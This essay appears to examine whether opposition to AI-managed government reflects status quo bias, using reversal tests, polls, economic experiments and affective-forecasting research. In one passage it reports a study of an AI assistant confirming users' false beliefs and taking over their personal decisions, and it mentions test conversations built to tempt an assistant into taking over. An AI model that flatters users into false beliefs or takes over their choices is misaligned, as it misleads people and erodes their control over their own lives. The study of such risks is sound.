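The reversal test needs a quantity that can go up or down, such as the share of decisions that AI systems make without a person's approval. Suppose someone thinks a somewhat larger share would make things worse. She should then ask whether a smaller share would make things better. Algorithms already do some of the work in medicine, finance, navigation and criminal justice, so the share could be reduced. If she would welcome a smaller share, she passes the test, as Sandel did with parents' control over their children. If not, she has to explain why today's level is best.

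It would be odd if the current level of AI use were the right one, because the level keeps changing. Someone who thought last year's level was right last year, and thinks this year's is right now, may simply approve of whatever exists, or she may have noticed that the systems had improved. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking her about a task for which AI use had grown but accuracy had not.

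A better defence is that institutions have already found the right level of delegation to AI by trial and error. Firms and public offices make serious mistakes if they delegate too much and fall behind if they delegate too little. This resembles the evolutionary argument about human intelligence and has the same weakness, since competition rewards profit or low costs, which may not be what makes people's lives go well. Competition also works slowly, so the present level may suit the AI systems of a few years ago.

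Another defence of today's level of delegation is that people can check only so many decisions. If officials have time to review most of what the systems recommend today, further delegation would produce decisions that nobody reviews, while less delegation would waste useful help. That would be a reason to think today's level is best. Bostrom and Ord accept a case of this kind in a footnote about equality. Raising or lowering the welfare of a person who has the average amount makes society less equal, so her present level is best for equality. People who defend today's level because of limits on checking can test themselves by asking whether they would accept more delegation if officials could review twice as much, as their argument implies they should.

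The share of decisions is also a crude measure, since a person may want more AI in diagnosing cancer and less in sentencing criminals. She would have to take the reversal test separately for each. Even then, the test gives little reason to doubt opposition to a change as large as moving to a society like Arden.

### A double reversal for AI management

A double reversal needs an outside event that makes AI management a way of keeping things as they are. Suppose an illness spreads through Brill and leaves most adults unable to concentrate for long, so officials make worse decisions about medical treatment. The country permanently hands some of these decisions to AI systems, just enough to restore the old standard. Fifty years later the illness is dying out. As officials recover, they will do their remaining work better, and treatment will become better than ever. Residents could return to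 the old standard by taking back the decisions they handed over.

If the officials should not take the decisions back, the resulting state is good enough to keep. Healthy officials and AI systems then share the work, just as they would have if Brill had delegated the same decisions without any illness. By Bostrom and Ord's argument, someone who would leave the systems in place therefore has a strong reason to accept the same delegation today.

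Unlike poisoning a water supply, taking decisions back from AI systems is not absurd. A resident of Brill could believe that people should make these decisions, even if that meant somewhat worse treatment. By then AI management has lasted fifty years and will continue if nobody acts, so attachment to the status quo would favour keeping it. Her wish to end it would therefore be better evidence of a stable value than a refusal to start it. However, she might still think of the period before the illness as normal, especially if she can remember it, so participants should imagine that they were born after the change.

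### Where the experience machine is a poor model

A country that keeps human rule can hand over power to AI later, but one that hands it over may never get it back. Suppose, with invented figures, that human rule is worth 50, and that AI rule has an 80 percent chance of being worth 60 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 20. Handing over power now has an expected value of 52. If a few years of waiting would show which value was correct, the country could hand over power if it was 60 and keep human rule if it was 20. Waiting would then have an expected value of 58, minus any loss from the delay. If that loss is less than 6, even people who expect AI rule to be better have reason to refuse for now.

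Residents of an AI-managed country who were equally uncertain would have the same reason to choose human rule while they could, because they could always return to AI rule later. Irreversibility by itself should therefore lower both the share who enter and the share who stay. It could explain a weak lean towards AI rule, but not a large gap between the two shares. In practice, residents would know much more about how AI rule had turned out, which could justify a gap.

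*A collective choice.* A country has to decide for everyone, unlike Nozick's user, who decides only for herself. Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, showed that rational voters with no bias or dislike of risk can reject a reform and yet vote to keep it once they have it. In a version of their example with 100 voters, 40 know that they will each gain 2 from a reform. Of the other 60, 20 will gain 2 and 40 will lose 2, but nobody knows who will be in which group. Each of these 60 expects to lose about 0.67, so the reform fails by 60 votes to 40. If someone imposed it anyway, 60 people would find that they had gained, and it would survive a later vote by 60 to 40.

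Fernandez and Rodrik were writing about trade reform. In Taiwan, South Korea, Chile and Turkey, authoritarian governments opened up trade against the wishes of businesses, which later became the policy's strongest defenders. Voters who rejected AI rule beforehand and defended it afterwards could be behaving like those businesses. The vignettes avoid this problem by promising the benefits to everyone who moves to Arden, which no real government could do.

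Voters in the model can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose 10 voters know they will gain 3 each, while 20 of the other 90 will gain 3 and 70 will lose 0.67. Each of the 90 expects a small gain, so everyone votes for the reform and 70 people regret it. Fernandez and Rodrik point out that voters can repeal such a reform once they discover how they have fared, which the residents of Arden could not do.

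Voters may also care about people who disagree with them. A participant who would happily move to Arden might vote against bringing its system to Brill, because her neighbours would have no choice. Researchers would need a separate version with a referendum to find out how common this is.

Someone who unplugs from Nozick's experience machine returns to a world that already works. A country that ended AI management would have to rebuild its public offices, perhaps after several generations in which nobody had learned to run them. Adopting AI management would also be disruptive, but the AI systems would do much of the work. Residents could therefore have a good reason to keep AI management even if they would prefer human rule in a country that already had it. The vignettes include Brill, a country already under human rule, so that participants who want human rule do not have to build it.

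*Shaped desires.* The managers of a real Arden might have influenced what its residents want through schooling, entertainment or the friends they choose for them. A poll in which 95 percent of residents wanted to stay could then reflect how well the managers had shaped their desires, which philosophers call adaptive preferences. Participants in the vignette experiment only imagine growing up in Arden, so they judge it with desires formed under human rule. Their answers show how the starting point affects people like themselves, but would not predict what real residents would say. Human societies also shape their members' desires, so a preference for human rule raises the same worry.

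Sparrow's argument from domination is about the relation between people and the AI systems that manage them. It depends much less on the share of decisions the systems make than on whether anyone can stop them. Sparrow would probably object more to a country that delegated only its hospitals and had no way of taking them back than to one that delegated nearly everything but kept a human court with the power to overrule the systems.

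The reversal test could be applied to the amount of domination in a society, but an opponent of domination passes easily because she wants less of it however much there is now, including from human employers and officials. Bostrom and Ord think their tests can still expose status quo bias in the parts of such an objection that concern consequences. For example, if someone objects to AI rule because powerless people become anxious and servile, we could ask her whether human bosses and officials now cause the right amount of anxiety.

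### Which answers would support which conclusion

The table gives some invented results. Each figure is the percentage choosing Arden.

| Enter from Brill | Stay in Arden | For Maria | What the pattern would support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 65 | 45 | Status quo bias, if people have no good reason to stay where they are |
| 15 | 20 | 18 | A stable preference for human rule |
| 80 | 85 | 83 | A stable preference for AI rule |
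| 25 | 65 | 80 | Neither, because something other than the starting point affected Maria's result |
| 55 | 35 | 45 | Neither, because people want to leave wherever they are |

With the first pattern, researchers would still have to rule out good reasons for staying. The vignettes remove the main ones by keeping families together and making similar work available, but participants may not believe these assurances. Their written explanations would help show why they chose to stay. Some might write "I would miss my town," a reasonable motive that the vignettes don't remove. It would be more puzzling if someone who would have stayed in Arden wrote "people should run their own country."

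The second pattern would be the best evidence that people value human rule, but a shared mistake could also produce it. People who expect AI systems to fail, regardless of the description, would choose Brill from any starting point. To test for this, researchers could vary what Arden offers, from one extra year of life to twenty. If more people chose Arden as the offer improved, they probably believed the offer and were weighing it against something they valued about Brill. If the share hardly changed, the result would be harder to interpret, because people who would not give up self-government for any number of extra years would give the same answers as people who did not believe the description.

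The questions about ratings and justice would help with those cases. If someone rates her own life at 9 in Arden and 7 in Brill but calls Brill more just, she has accepted that the systems work and objects to Arden for reasons other than her own welfare.

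## What people say and choose when AI makes the decisions

Pollsters have asked many people whether AI should help govern, but have not asked anyone to choose between Arden and Brill. Other researchers have studied people who let a machine make decisions for them, but the stakes were small or the people could stop at any time.

### Polls on AI in government

Visitors to the Future of Life Institute's website could pick their favourite of Tegmark's twelve scenarios and say who should be in control if superintelligence arrived. The first 14,866 respondents were volunteers, and many had presumably read Tegmark's book or already followed the institute's work, so the public may want something quite different. A random sample of that size would give percentages accurate to within about one point, but adding more volunteers of the same kind would not make the results more representative.

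A single favourite is also hard to interpret. Supporters of AI rule could split their votes between the benevolent dictator and the protector god, which would make AI rule look less popular than it is. Someone's favourite might just be the future she disliked least.

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey with a much better sample. In June 2025, Pew surveyed 5,023 American adults from a panel that recruits members by randomly sampling home addresses. Respondents could say that AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various tasks, or that they were not sure. Sixty percent wanted AI to have no role in making decisions about how to govern the country, while 27 percent would accept a big or small one. A role could be anything from summarizing evidence for ministers to making decisions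 that nobody can overrule, so many of the 27 percent may have had something much weaker than Arden's system in mind.

International surveys of public attitudes to AI by the Collective Intelligence Project seem more favourable. In the fourth round, nearly 38 percent of 1,052 participants in 68 countries believed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives, according to *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*. In the ninth round, the share was 36.6 percent of 1,103 participants in 69 countries. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* describes the sample as globally representative, but participants answer through an interface that uses AI, so people who distrust AI may be less willing to take part, which would raise the figures.

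Some of the project's results have been misreported. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports that 58 percent of participants trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusted elected officials to do the same. Other accounts, including the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*, say that 58 percent trust chatbots more than their representatives. But some people may trust both, so the two percentages show only that between 30 and 58 percent trusted the chatbot and not the officials. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* also gives 58 percent as the share who think AI could make better decisions than local elected representatives. That figure may come from a different question or from confusion with the trust result. The lower figure is safer because two separate rounds produced it.

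A participant could agree that AI could make better decisions than politicians and still think that people should govern themselves, just as someone might admit that her sister would choose her a better husband and still want to choose for herself. A participant may also agree because she thinks badly of her politicians. The World Economic Forum's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (2019) reports an older European poll in which a quarter of people preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions, and their answers may also reflect a low opinion of politicians.

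Another statement in the Collective Intelligence Project's surveys addresses authority more directly. Only 28 percent agreed that an AI system should go against existing rules or authorities when its calculations point to a better result. But some of those who disagreed may have doubted the calculations.

That doubt affects all these polls, because respondents were not asked to assume that the AI systems work. Those who expect failure have good reason to oppose AI rule whatever they think of human rule. In a 2026 survey by the consultancy BCG, the most common worry about AI in government was job loss (32 percent), followed closely by the accuracy of AI decisions. Neither worry applies to Arden, where people have work and the systems decide well.

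Respondents to the Pew survey may have been thinking about more than mistakes. Sixty-one percent accepted at least a small role for AI in identifying criminal suspects, where an error could send an innocent person to prison. But 66 percent wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and 73 percent wanted none in advising people about their faith in God. A wrongful arrest is usually worse than a bad introduction, so people who cared only about the harm done by errors should have been more willing to accept AI in matchmaking than in identifying suspects. They may think that people should work out love and faith for themselves, but they may also think that AI is hopeless at both. A pollster could find out by asking whether they would accept an AI matchmaker whose couples stayed happier for longer.

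In their own lives, 73 percent of the same respondents would let AI assist them with day-to-day activities at least a little, though only 13 percent would let it assist them a lot. Sixty-one percent wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. These answers are compatible, because a person who lets an AI system plan her meals can stop tomorrow. Her willingness to accept help she can stop is poor evidence about whether she would accept managers nobody can remove. Participants in the Collective Intelligence Project's ninth round likewise strongly preferred AI help that informed their choices but let them decide.

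### How good people want an ideal world to be

*How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) tested the "maximization principle", the assumption that people want as much of a good thing as possible once nothing stands in the way. In two studies, with 2,392 and 6,239 participants, people reported what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence they would choose for themselves if they could have any level they liked.

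Hornsey and colleagues found that people in "holistic" cultures, which emphasize contradiction, change and context, chose less of each of these goods than people elsewhere. Briefly's *How Much Happiness Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, a short news summary, reports that people usually chose 70 to 80 percent of the maximum. Hornsey told Medical Xpress (2018) that people have "complex, blended notions of perfection" that include both light and dark.

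A person who would choose to be less happy than she could be seems to be a problem for hedonism, because if her judgment is sound, pleasure is not all that matters to her welfare. But she may have imagined that permanent happiness would make her careless or dull her enjoyment of good days. In that case she has not accepted the premise that she could have maximum happiness, and her answer is another instance of imaginative resistance. She may also tend to avoid the ends of scales.

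The result also counts against critics of AI rule, not only against hedonists, because participants in holistic cultures wanted less freedom too. Someone content with three quarters of the greatest possible freedom might accept a good deal of management. However, participants may have taken "freedom" to mean an absence of rules, whereas Sparrow objects to a power that nobody can check. Someone could want plenty of rules and still want to be able to vote out the people who make them.

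Status quo bias might also explain why people choose moderate ideals. Researchers could test this by asking each participant for her present level of happiness as well as her ideal. If people who rate their present happiness at 70 choose 75 as their ideal, and people who rate theirs at 50 choose 55, they are probably adjusting upwards from what they have.

The cultural differences disappeared when participants described an ideal society instead of an ideal life for themselves. Researchers therefore cannot assume that someone who wants only moderate happiness for herself would object to a society that offered everyone more. The vignettes about Arden include questions about both one's own life and society, and people may reasonably answer the two differently.

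Whole societies seem much harder to like than single improvements. Holden Karnofsky's *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports an informal survey in which several hundred people rated descriptions of utopias, some from existing books and some his own. None averaged 4 or higher on a five-point scale. But his *Visualizing Utopia* notes that several individual features scored at least 4.5, including "no one goes hungry" and the absence of violent conflict.

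He thinks that utopias sound dull because they lack conflict, uniform because a detailed picture shows everybody living in much the same way, and alien because they leave out things people value but would not think to mention. Utopias may also sound unappealing because a longer description contains more things to dislike. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 percent of readers like each of a description's five features, and that liking one is unrelated to liking another. Only 59 percent will like all five. Readers who dislike a long description of an AI-managed society may therefore be reacting to a feature that has nothing to do with AI.

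The highest-scoring utopia let people do whatever they wanted as long as they did not interfere with anyone else. A government-centred utopia scored very badly, although most respondents leaned left politically. The winning description also said that everyone could afford whatever they wanted and had strong friendships and enjoyable days, so it is unclear from its score how much the freedom contributed or whether people put freedom first.

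Karnofsky also describes a world with a waiting room and four doors, each leading to a different utopia. Citizens choose a door and a rule for reconsidering their choice later. He finds this arrangement fairly satisfying, but not any of the four worlds by itself. This is one person's reaction, but researchers could test it with an inexpensive experiment in which they describe the same AI-managed society to two groups, tell only one group that residents may leave at any time, and compare the ratings. They would also need ratings of an equally detailed society run by humans, because a low score for the AI-managed one might only reflect people's usual lack of enthusiasm for utopias.

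### An algorithm that divides money

Experiments can make people live with the decision-maker they choose. In *Ruled by Robots*, Chugunova and Luhan (2024) let people earn money and then asked them to choose whether a human or an algorithm should redistribute it.

The 212 participants, nearly all of them students, came from a pool at the University of Hamburg and took part online. Chugunova and Luhan had them win tokens in three tasks that represented different sources of income: luck (a coin toss), effort (counting zeros in grids of digits against the clock) and talent (solving a puzzle from an intelligence test). The researchers then put participants in pairs and showed them what each had earned. Both members of a pair named the decision-maker they wanted, and if they disagreed, the choice was made at random. For each kind of token, the decision-maker could change nothing, split the tokens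 evenly or give them all to one person.

The human decision-maker was a stranger with no stake in the result, whose only instruction was to "make a fair decision". The algorithm used answers from an earlier survey of 506 people in Britain and Germany. For example, when one person had earned 100 tokens through effort and her partner none, about 76 percent of respondents had left the tokens where they were, so the algorithm did the same with a probability of about 76 percent. Participants knew that it relied on the views of several hundred people, but not exactly how.

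Each participant chose six times, with a different partner each time, and they chose the algorithm about 63 percent of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected most people to prefer a human unless they feared bias. To introduce that fear, they told some participants which of two paintings their partner and the human decision-maker had liked, since a shared taste can lead people to favour one another. This hardly affected the choices: participants chose the algorithm 63.3 percent of the time without this information and 63.9 percent with it. Participants who disliked risk were no more likely than others to choose the algorithm.

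However, the algorithm represented hundreds of people and the human was only one, so the choice was not just between a person and a machine. Someone might have preferred the algorithm for the same reason she would prefer a jury to a single juror. Chugunova and Luhan defend the comparison as realistic, because most algorithms use data and individual managers make many decisions. That is fair, but we still don't know whether the participants liked having a machine decide or liked having many people's opinions inform the decision.

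After the last round, participants saw all six results, learned who had made each decision, and rated how satisfied they were with it and how fair it was. Both scales had seven points. The table gives the estimated effect of three features of a decision, with the other features held constant:

| Feature of the decision | Satisfaction | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| A human made it | +0.25 | +0.24 |
| It followed no consistent principle of fairness | −0.78 | −1.38 |
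| The participant lost tokens overall | −0.52 | −0.90 |

So people preferred the algorithm beforehand and liked human decisions slightly better afterwards. Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?* said readers would be "much happier" if humans decided, which greatly exaggerates a difference of a quarter of a point. The algorithm also followed no consistent principle in 13 percent of its decisions, compared with 3 percent for the humans, because it treated each kind of token separately. By the figures in the table, this would have lowered its ratings by about another 0.08 points for satisfaction and 0.14 for fairness. Better programming could remove that part of the difference.

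Even the quarter-point advantage of human decisions is uncertain. When Chugunova and Luhan ran another analysis that included people who were assigned a decision-maker, the advantage fell to 0.17 points for satisfaction and 0.12 for fairness, and neither difference was statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The results for humans also depend on only about 20 decision-makers, who may have been unusually agreeable.

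If the difference is real, participants may have wrongly predicted which decisions they would like, or they may have chosen for some reason other than their own satisfaction. A patient can sensibly choose the more skilful surgeon and still enjoy her appointments less than she would have with a friendlier one. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because participants made all six choices before they saw any results. A seventh choice, made after the results, would have helped. Many people switching to a human would have supported the first explanation, while people staying with the algorithm despite liking its decisions less would have supported the second.

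Such a gap means different things under different theories of well-being. On a simple desire theory, people who get the decision-maker they want are better off in that respect, even if they complain about the result. A hedonist would look at how they feel, although annoyance over a few euros has little effect on anyone's happiness. An informed-desire theorist would want to see the seventh choice. In the experiment, participants who got the decision-maker they had asked for were no more satisfied than those who did not.

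The groups without a choice also provide a small test of whether people value having a say. Chugunova and Luhan expected that they would, since earlier experiments suggest that people value the right to decide for its own sake. But having a choice raised satisfaction by only 0.04 points, with a margin of error of about 0.24 either way, so a modest benefit is still possible. Participants had little say in any case. A partner who disagreed could cancel their choice, and nobody could dismiss the algorithm after a bad decision, which is the power critics of AI rule care about most.

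The students' 63 percent preference for the algorithm is compatible with 60 percent of Americans wanting AI kept out of governing. The students were replacing an anonymous stranger with an algorithm for a few minutes, while the Americans were thinking of a whole country and could compare AI with any government they chose.

### Handing decisions to AI assistants

Some people already let AI systems make personal decisions for them outside experiments. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain both list Anthropic, which makes Claude, as their affiliation. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had AI models classify and summarize the conversations.

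Sharma and colleagues count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions do not fit her values. Relying on a machine does not by itself make someone disempowered. A person who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars has lost a skill, but she still goes where she wants to go. Since researchers can seldom tell from a conversation what a user values, they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for conversations in which the assistant confirmed doubtful beliefs, or in which users asked it to settle moral questions or left personal decisions to it.

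Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of these. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1 percent of those about software, which made up roughly 40 percent of all use.

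In the summaries, some users asked the assistant what to write to a romantic partner, sent its words unchanged, and came back for the next message. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. These users had given the assistant something like the authority of Arden's managers over small parts of their lives. But they could stop using it and ask a friend, so their behavior is little evidence of how people would act if they could not leave.

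Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs up than average. Ratings were well below average, however, when the conversation showed that a user had actually acted against her values or made a judgment that was not her own. Users who had come to believe something false because of the assistant still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know it was false.

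An AI system could therefore earn high approval while leaving people misinformed or acting in ways they will regret. This is a reason to distrust approval ratings from a real AI-managed society, particularly if its designers had trained the systems to win approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a related worry with a preference model, a program that scores an assistant's possible replies during training so that the assistant learns to produce replies people like. On 360 invented conversations designed to tempt an assistant into taking over, choosing the highest-scoring replies did not make disempowering replies much more or less common.

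The ratings also have limits. Users choose whether to leave one, and a rating applies to the whole conversation, so a user may have been pleased with something else in it. Nobody knows whether the same user would have given a higher rating to a reply that returned the decision to her.

The classifications are also less certain than their reported agreement with human ratings suggests. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95 percent of the AI model's ratings came within one level of a human's on a four-level scale (none, mild, moderate and severe). But a model that always answered "mild" would come within one level on every conversation except those that humans rated severe. The researchers warn against treating their rates as precise. They also found that moderate and severe cases became more common in the rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025, but could not say whether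 the assistant had changed or different people had begun to use it and rate it.

Users' regrets are better evidence about value than the rates are, because they come from people who have tried delegation. One group of conversations included about 50 instances in which users had sent partners or relatives messages that the assistant had drafted or coached, and many regretted it. One said "it wasn't me", and another wished she had listened to her own intuition. They seem to have objected to the loss of their own voice, which would support the view that running one's own life is part of living well.

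But many of these messages had gone badly, ending in quarrels, rejection or blocked numbers. A user whose AI-written message won her partner back had little reason to return and complain. The regrets could therefore come mostly from bad results, which users then explained by feeling that the messages were inauthentic. The study's definition doesn't settle this, because it classes inauthentic judgments as disempowering without showing that they leave people worse off. It would be more useful to ask people whose messages succeeded. If they also wished they had written their own, even though the assistant had done it better, that would be evidence that they valued doing it themselves.

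## How well people foresee life under changed conditions

Someone who reads about Arden and says she would be miserable there is predicting her feelings in a place she has never lived. Psychologists call this affective forecasting. If such forecasts tend to be wrong, surveys of people who live under human rule may partly record these errors. Asking people after a change avoids forecasting, but by then they may have got used to it.

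### Overestimated reactions

*Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) compared people's forecasts of how they would feel after an event with the feelings of others who had been through it. In the first study, 532 students at the University of Texas rated their general happiness from 1 to 7. The 194 who had never been through a breakup also predicted how happy they would be two months after one, and their predictions averaged 3.89. The 36 whose relationships had ended within the past two months rated their current happiness at 5.42 on average, about the same as those who had never had a breakup (5.27).

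The students were better at predicting how good events would affect them. Single students expected to score 5.79 six months into a new relationship, and students in relationships averaged between 5.7 and 5.9.

Some of the students who had been through a breakup had presumably chosen it, while the forecasters may have imagined a partner leaving them. Gilbert and colleagues therefore turned to tenure decisions, since hardly any assistant professor wants to be denied tenure. The 33 assistant professors who replied expected to average 5.90 over the five years after getting tenure and 3.42 over the five years after failing to get it. Among former assistant professors who had received their decision within the past five years, those who got tenure averaged 5.24 and those who didn't averaged 4.71. The actual gap was about 0.5 points, compared with the gap of about 2.5 that the forecasters expected.

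But only seven people had recently failed to get tenure, and their ratings varied widely. The true average for people in their position could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.9 to 6.5, which includes the forecast. The breakup study is stronger evidence because it had more people and a larger forecasting error.

Gilbert and colleagues list six possible causes of such errors. People may imagine the wrong version of an event, or hold false theories about what makes them happy. They may exaggerate to brace or motivate themselves. They may start from their first reaction and allow too little for time passing, or forget that other things will be going on in their lives. The sixth cause is "immune neglect". People are good at making the best of a bad outcome, for example by deciding that an ex-partner was never right for them, but they do not foresee doing so. Immune neglect leads them to overestimate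 only their bad feelings, which could explain why the students were more accurate about how romance would feel than about how heartbreak would.

### How large the error is

Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, argue that researchers' questions have made people look worse at predicting their feelings than they are. In a typical study, participants imagine that a candidate has won an election and predict how happy they will be "in general" a few days later. Many take this to mean how they will feel about the result. After the election, the researchers ask how happy they are in general without mentioning the election, so these participants report their overall happiness rather than the feelings they predicted.

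To see how much this matters, Levine and colleagues combined 84 studies with 9,870 participants. They measured the error in standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's ratings vary, in which 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. Across all the studies, people overestimated their feelings by 0.55. The error depended on what researchers asked about people's actual feelings, and when:

| Question about actual feelings | Asked immediately | Asked after a delay |
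|---|---|---|
| Feelings in general | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Feelings about the event | −0.01 | 0.37 |

Only the 0.80 differed significantly from zero.

Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert replied in *The impact bias is alive and well* (2013) that the analysis left out contrary studies, misclassified others, and pooled conditions that researchers had designed to have opposite effects. Their corrections raised the 0.37 to 0.53. According to *Like Schrödinger's Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* (Levine, Lench and colleagues, 2013), the corrections also raised the −0.01 to 0.50, or to 0.35 without the most disputed studies. On those figures, people overestimate even their immediate feelings about an event. Levine and colleagues reject much of the recoding and complain that Wilson and Gilbert changed individual studies without applying the same rules to all of them.

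Part of the dispute was over whether two minutes counts as a delay, so Levine and colleagues ran an experiment. Participants who read a summary of a newspaper article about a child's death predicted how bad the full article would make them feel, averaging 4.92 on a nine-point scale. Those who read the article and answered at once averaged 4.33. The average was 3.41 for those who first answered a few questions about things like the quality of the writing, and 2.93 for those who first watched a neutral two-minute video. Levine and colleagues found no significant difference between the forecast and the immediate reaction, but the experiment could easily have missed a small one. The results showed more clearly that the feeling faded quickly once people had something else to think about.

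Both sides agree that people overestimate how much an event will change their general mood. This forecast matters most to a hedonist who wants to know how happy Arden's residents would be. But people can have strong feelings about an event even when their general mood hasn't changed. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which people kept electronic diaries before and after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A few months after the attacks, their daily moods were no worse than before, yet when researchers asked about the attacks, they reported intense anxiety, sadness and anger. A resident of Arden might likewise resent the AI managers whenever she thought about them, but rarely think about them. A hedonist would say she loses very little, but a desire theorist would count her unfulfilled wish for a say even when she was not thinking about it.

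People predict very accurately whether an event will feel good or bad, according to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting*. It is less clear whether they can do this for a whole way of life, which contains thousands of events.

### Judging a life from outside

Schkade and Kahneman (1998), in *Does Living in California Make People Happy?*, asked 1,993 students at two universities in the Midwest and two in Southern California to rate satisfaction with life on a scale from −5 to +5. Some rated their own lives, and others rated the life of a student with the same values and interests at one of the other universities. After adjustment for differences such as ethnicity, students' ratings of their own lives differed by only 0.01 points between the regions. But both groups expected Californians to be more satisfied, Midwesterners by 0.57 points and Californians by 0.64.

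The students were right that Californians enjoyed their weather more. Satisfaction with winter weather was about four points higher in California. But they were wrong to think this made much difference to life as a whole. Schkade and Kahneman call this a focusing illusion. People who compare two places attend to whatever distinguishes them, and give it more weight than it has for residents, who mostly think about other things.

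The study did not follow anyone who moved, so it cannot show how moving would affect a particular student. Californians may also rate their lives by a higher standard, so equal ratings could hide a real difference. But if higher standards fully explained the equal ratings, ratings of the weather should have been equal too.

The vignettes about Arden and Brill include little about either country except who makes the decisions and how long people live. This could easily produce a focusing illusion, leading readers to exaggerate the effects of both the AI managers and the three extra years. Levine and colleagues describe a study in which college football fans overestimated how much a game would affect their happiness, but less so after considering what else would be on their minds. To reduce the illusion here, participants could write down what they would do on an ordinary Tuesday in each country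 before choosing one.

Outsiders also misjudge life with illness and disability. Schkade and Kahneman asked 119 students how often paraplegics were in good and bad moods. Students who had never known a paraplegic guessed 43 percent bad and 32 percent good, while those with a paraplegic friend or relative guessed 20 percent bad and 53 percent good. Students who knew a paraplegic may have wanted to think that person was happy, but they had also seen how the person lived.

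Similar gaps appear when people rate health conditions. In 1978, David Sackett and George Torrance asked people how much of their remaining life they would give up to avoid a medical condition. On a scale where 0 is as bad as death and 1 is full health, the general public rated life on kidney dialysis at 0.39, and dialysis patients rated it at 0.56. In 2005, Jason Riis and colleagues gave 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people handheld computers that asked about their mood many times over a week. The patients' moods were nearly as good as those of the healthy people, who had expected dialysis to make them much less happy.

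The public overestimated how bad dialysis was, but the patients also thought it was very bad. Their rating of 0.56 implies that they would give up 44 percent of their remaining years to be healthy. They wanted to escape dialysis for reasons that did not show in their daily moods, and the people of Arden could similarly be cheerful and still want their government back.

Asking people who have lived under both conditions does not always show which is better. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2006) compared patients who had a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that drains the bowel into a bag, with former patients whose colostomies had been reversed. The former patients said they would give up more of their lives to avoid having a colostomy than the current patients would. The former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped, or the current patients may have been making the best of something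 they could not change.

### Changes in a person's own values

Even an accurate forecast of one's feelings may not be enough, because values can change too. Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 for *The End of History Illusion* (2013). In the part about values, they asked some participants to rate the importance of things like security, tradition and success as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later. They then compared, for example, 30-year-olds looking forward with 40-year-olds looking back over the same decade of life. At every age, people looking back reported more change than people looking forward expected.

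The people looking back might have exaggerated how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues checked the recalled changes in personality against a survey that measured the same adults twice, about ten years apart, but they had no such check for values.

There is also a statistical objection. Suppose a woman rates tradition at 50 out of 100, and in ten years her rating is equally likely to be 40 or 60. Her best single guess is 50, although it is certain to be wrong by 10 points. If everyone guessed this way, researchers would record no expected change and a great deal of actual change, even though nobody had made an error. To avoid this, they would have to ask people how much they expect to change, regardless of direction.

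If the illusion is real, a reader who rejects Arden because she cares about self-government may underestimate how likely she is to care less about it after ten years there. Knowing this would help her predict what she will say later, but it would not help her judge whether her present or later values are better.

### Congestion charging in Stockholm and Gothenburg

Governments sometimes impose a change that people oppose, and pollsters then ask the same population about it again. Stockholm's congestion charge is a well-documented example. The Green party made a trial of the charge a condition of supporting a Social Democratic national government, although the city's Social Democratic leader had promised voters that there would be no charge. From January to July 2006, drivers paid to cross the inner-city boundary. Traffic across it fell by about a fifth, and congestion fell by 30 to 50 percent.

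*The Stockholm congestion charges* traces support for the charge over seven years:

| Date | Situation | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2004 and spring 2005 | Trial planned | 40% |
| Just before January 2006 | Trial about to start | 36% |
| First half of 2006 | Trial under way | 52% |
| September 2006 (referendum) | Charge switched off | 53% |
| December 2007 | Charge permanent since August | 66% |
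| August 2009 | Charge permanent | 74% |
| May 2011 | Charge permanent | Over 70% |

The survey questions varied, and the 2009 figure combines people who wanted to keep the charge as it was with those who wanted to raise it. The Harvard Graduate School of Design (2020) puts support just before the trial at 43 percent rather than 36. On either figure, the charge gained majority support only after people had lived with it.

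The trial ended on July 31, so people had been driving free of charge for seven weeks when they voted in the September referendum. If they had simply preferred the existing arrangement, they should have voted to leave the charge off, but 53 percent voted to bring it back. Some voters may still have thought of the charge as normal after the seven-month trial. Even so, voters had recently lived both with and without the charge, and hardly anyone has that kind of experience when judging a new policy.

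The vote covered only the city itself. Transport & Environment's *Stockholm votes ‘yes’ to congestion charging* notes that 14 of the 25 other municipalities in Greater Stockholm held their own votes. Across all the referendums combined, a majority opposed the charge. But the additional votes took place only where centre-right parties governed and polls already showed opposition, so the total does not fairly represent the region either.

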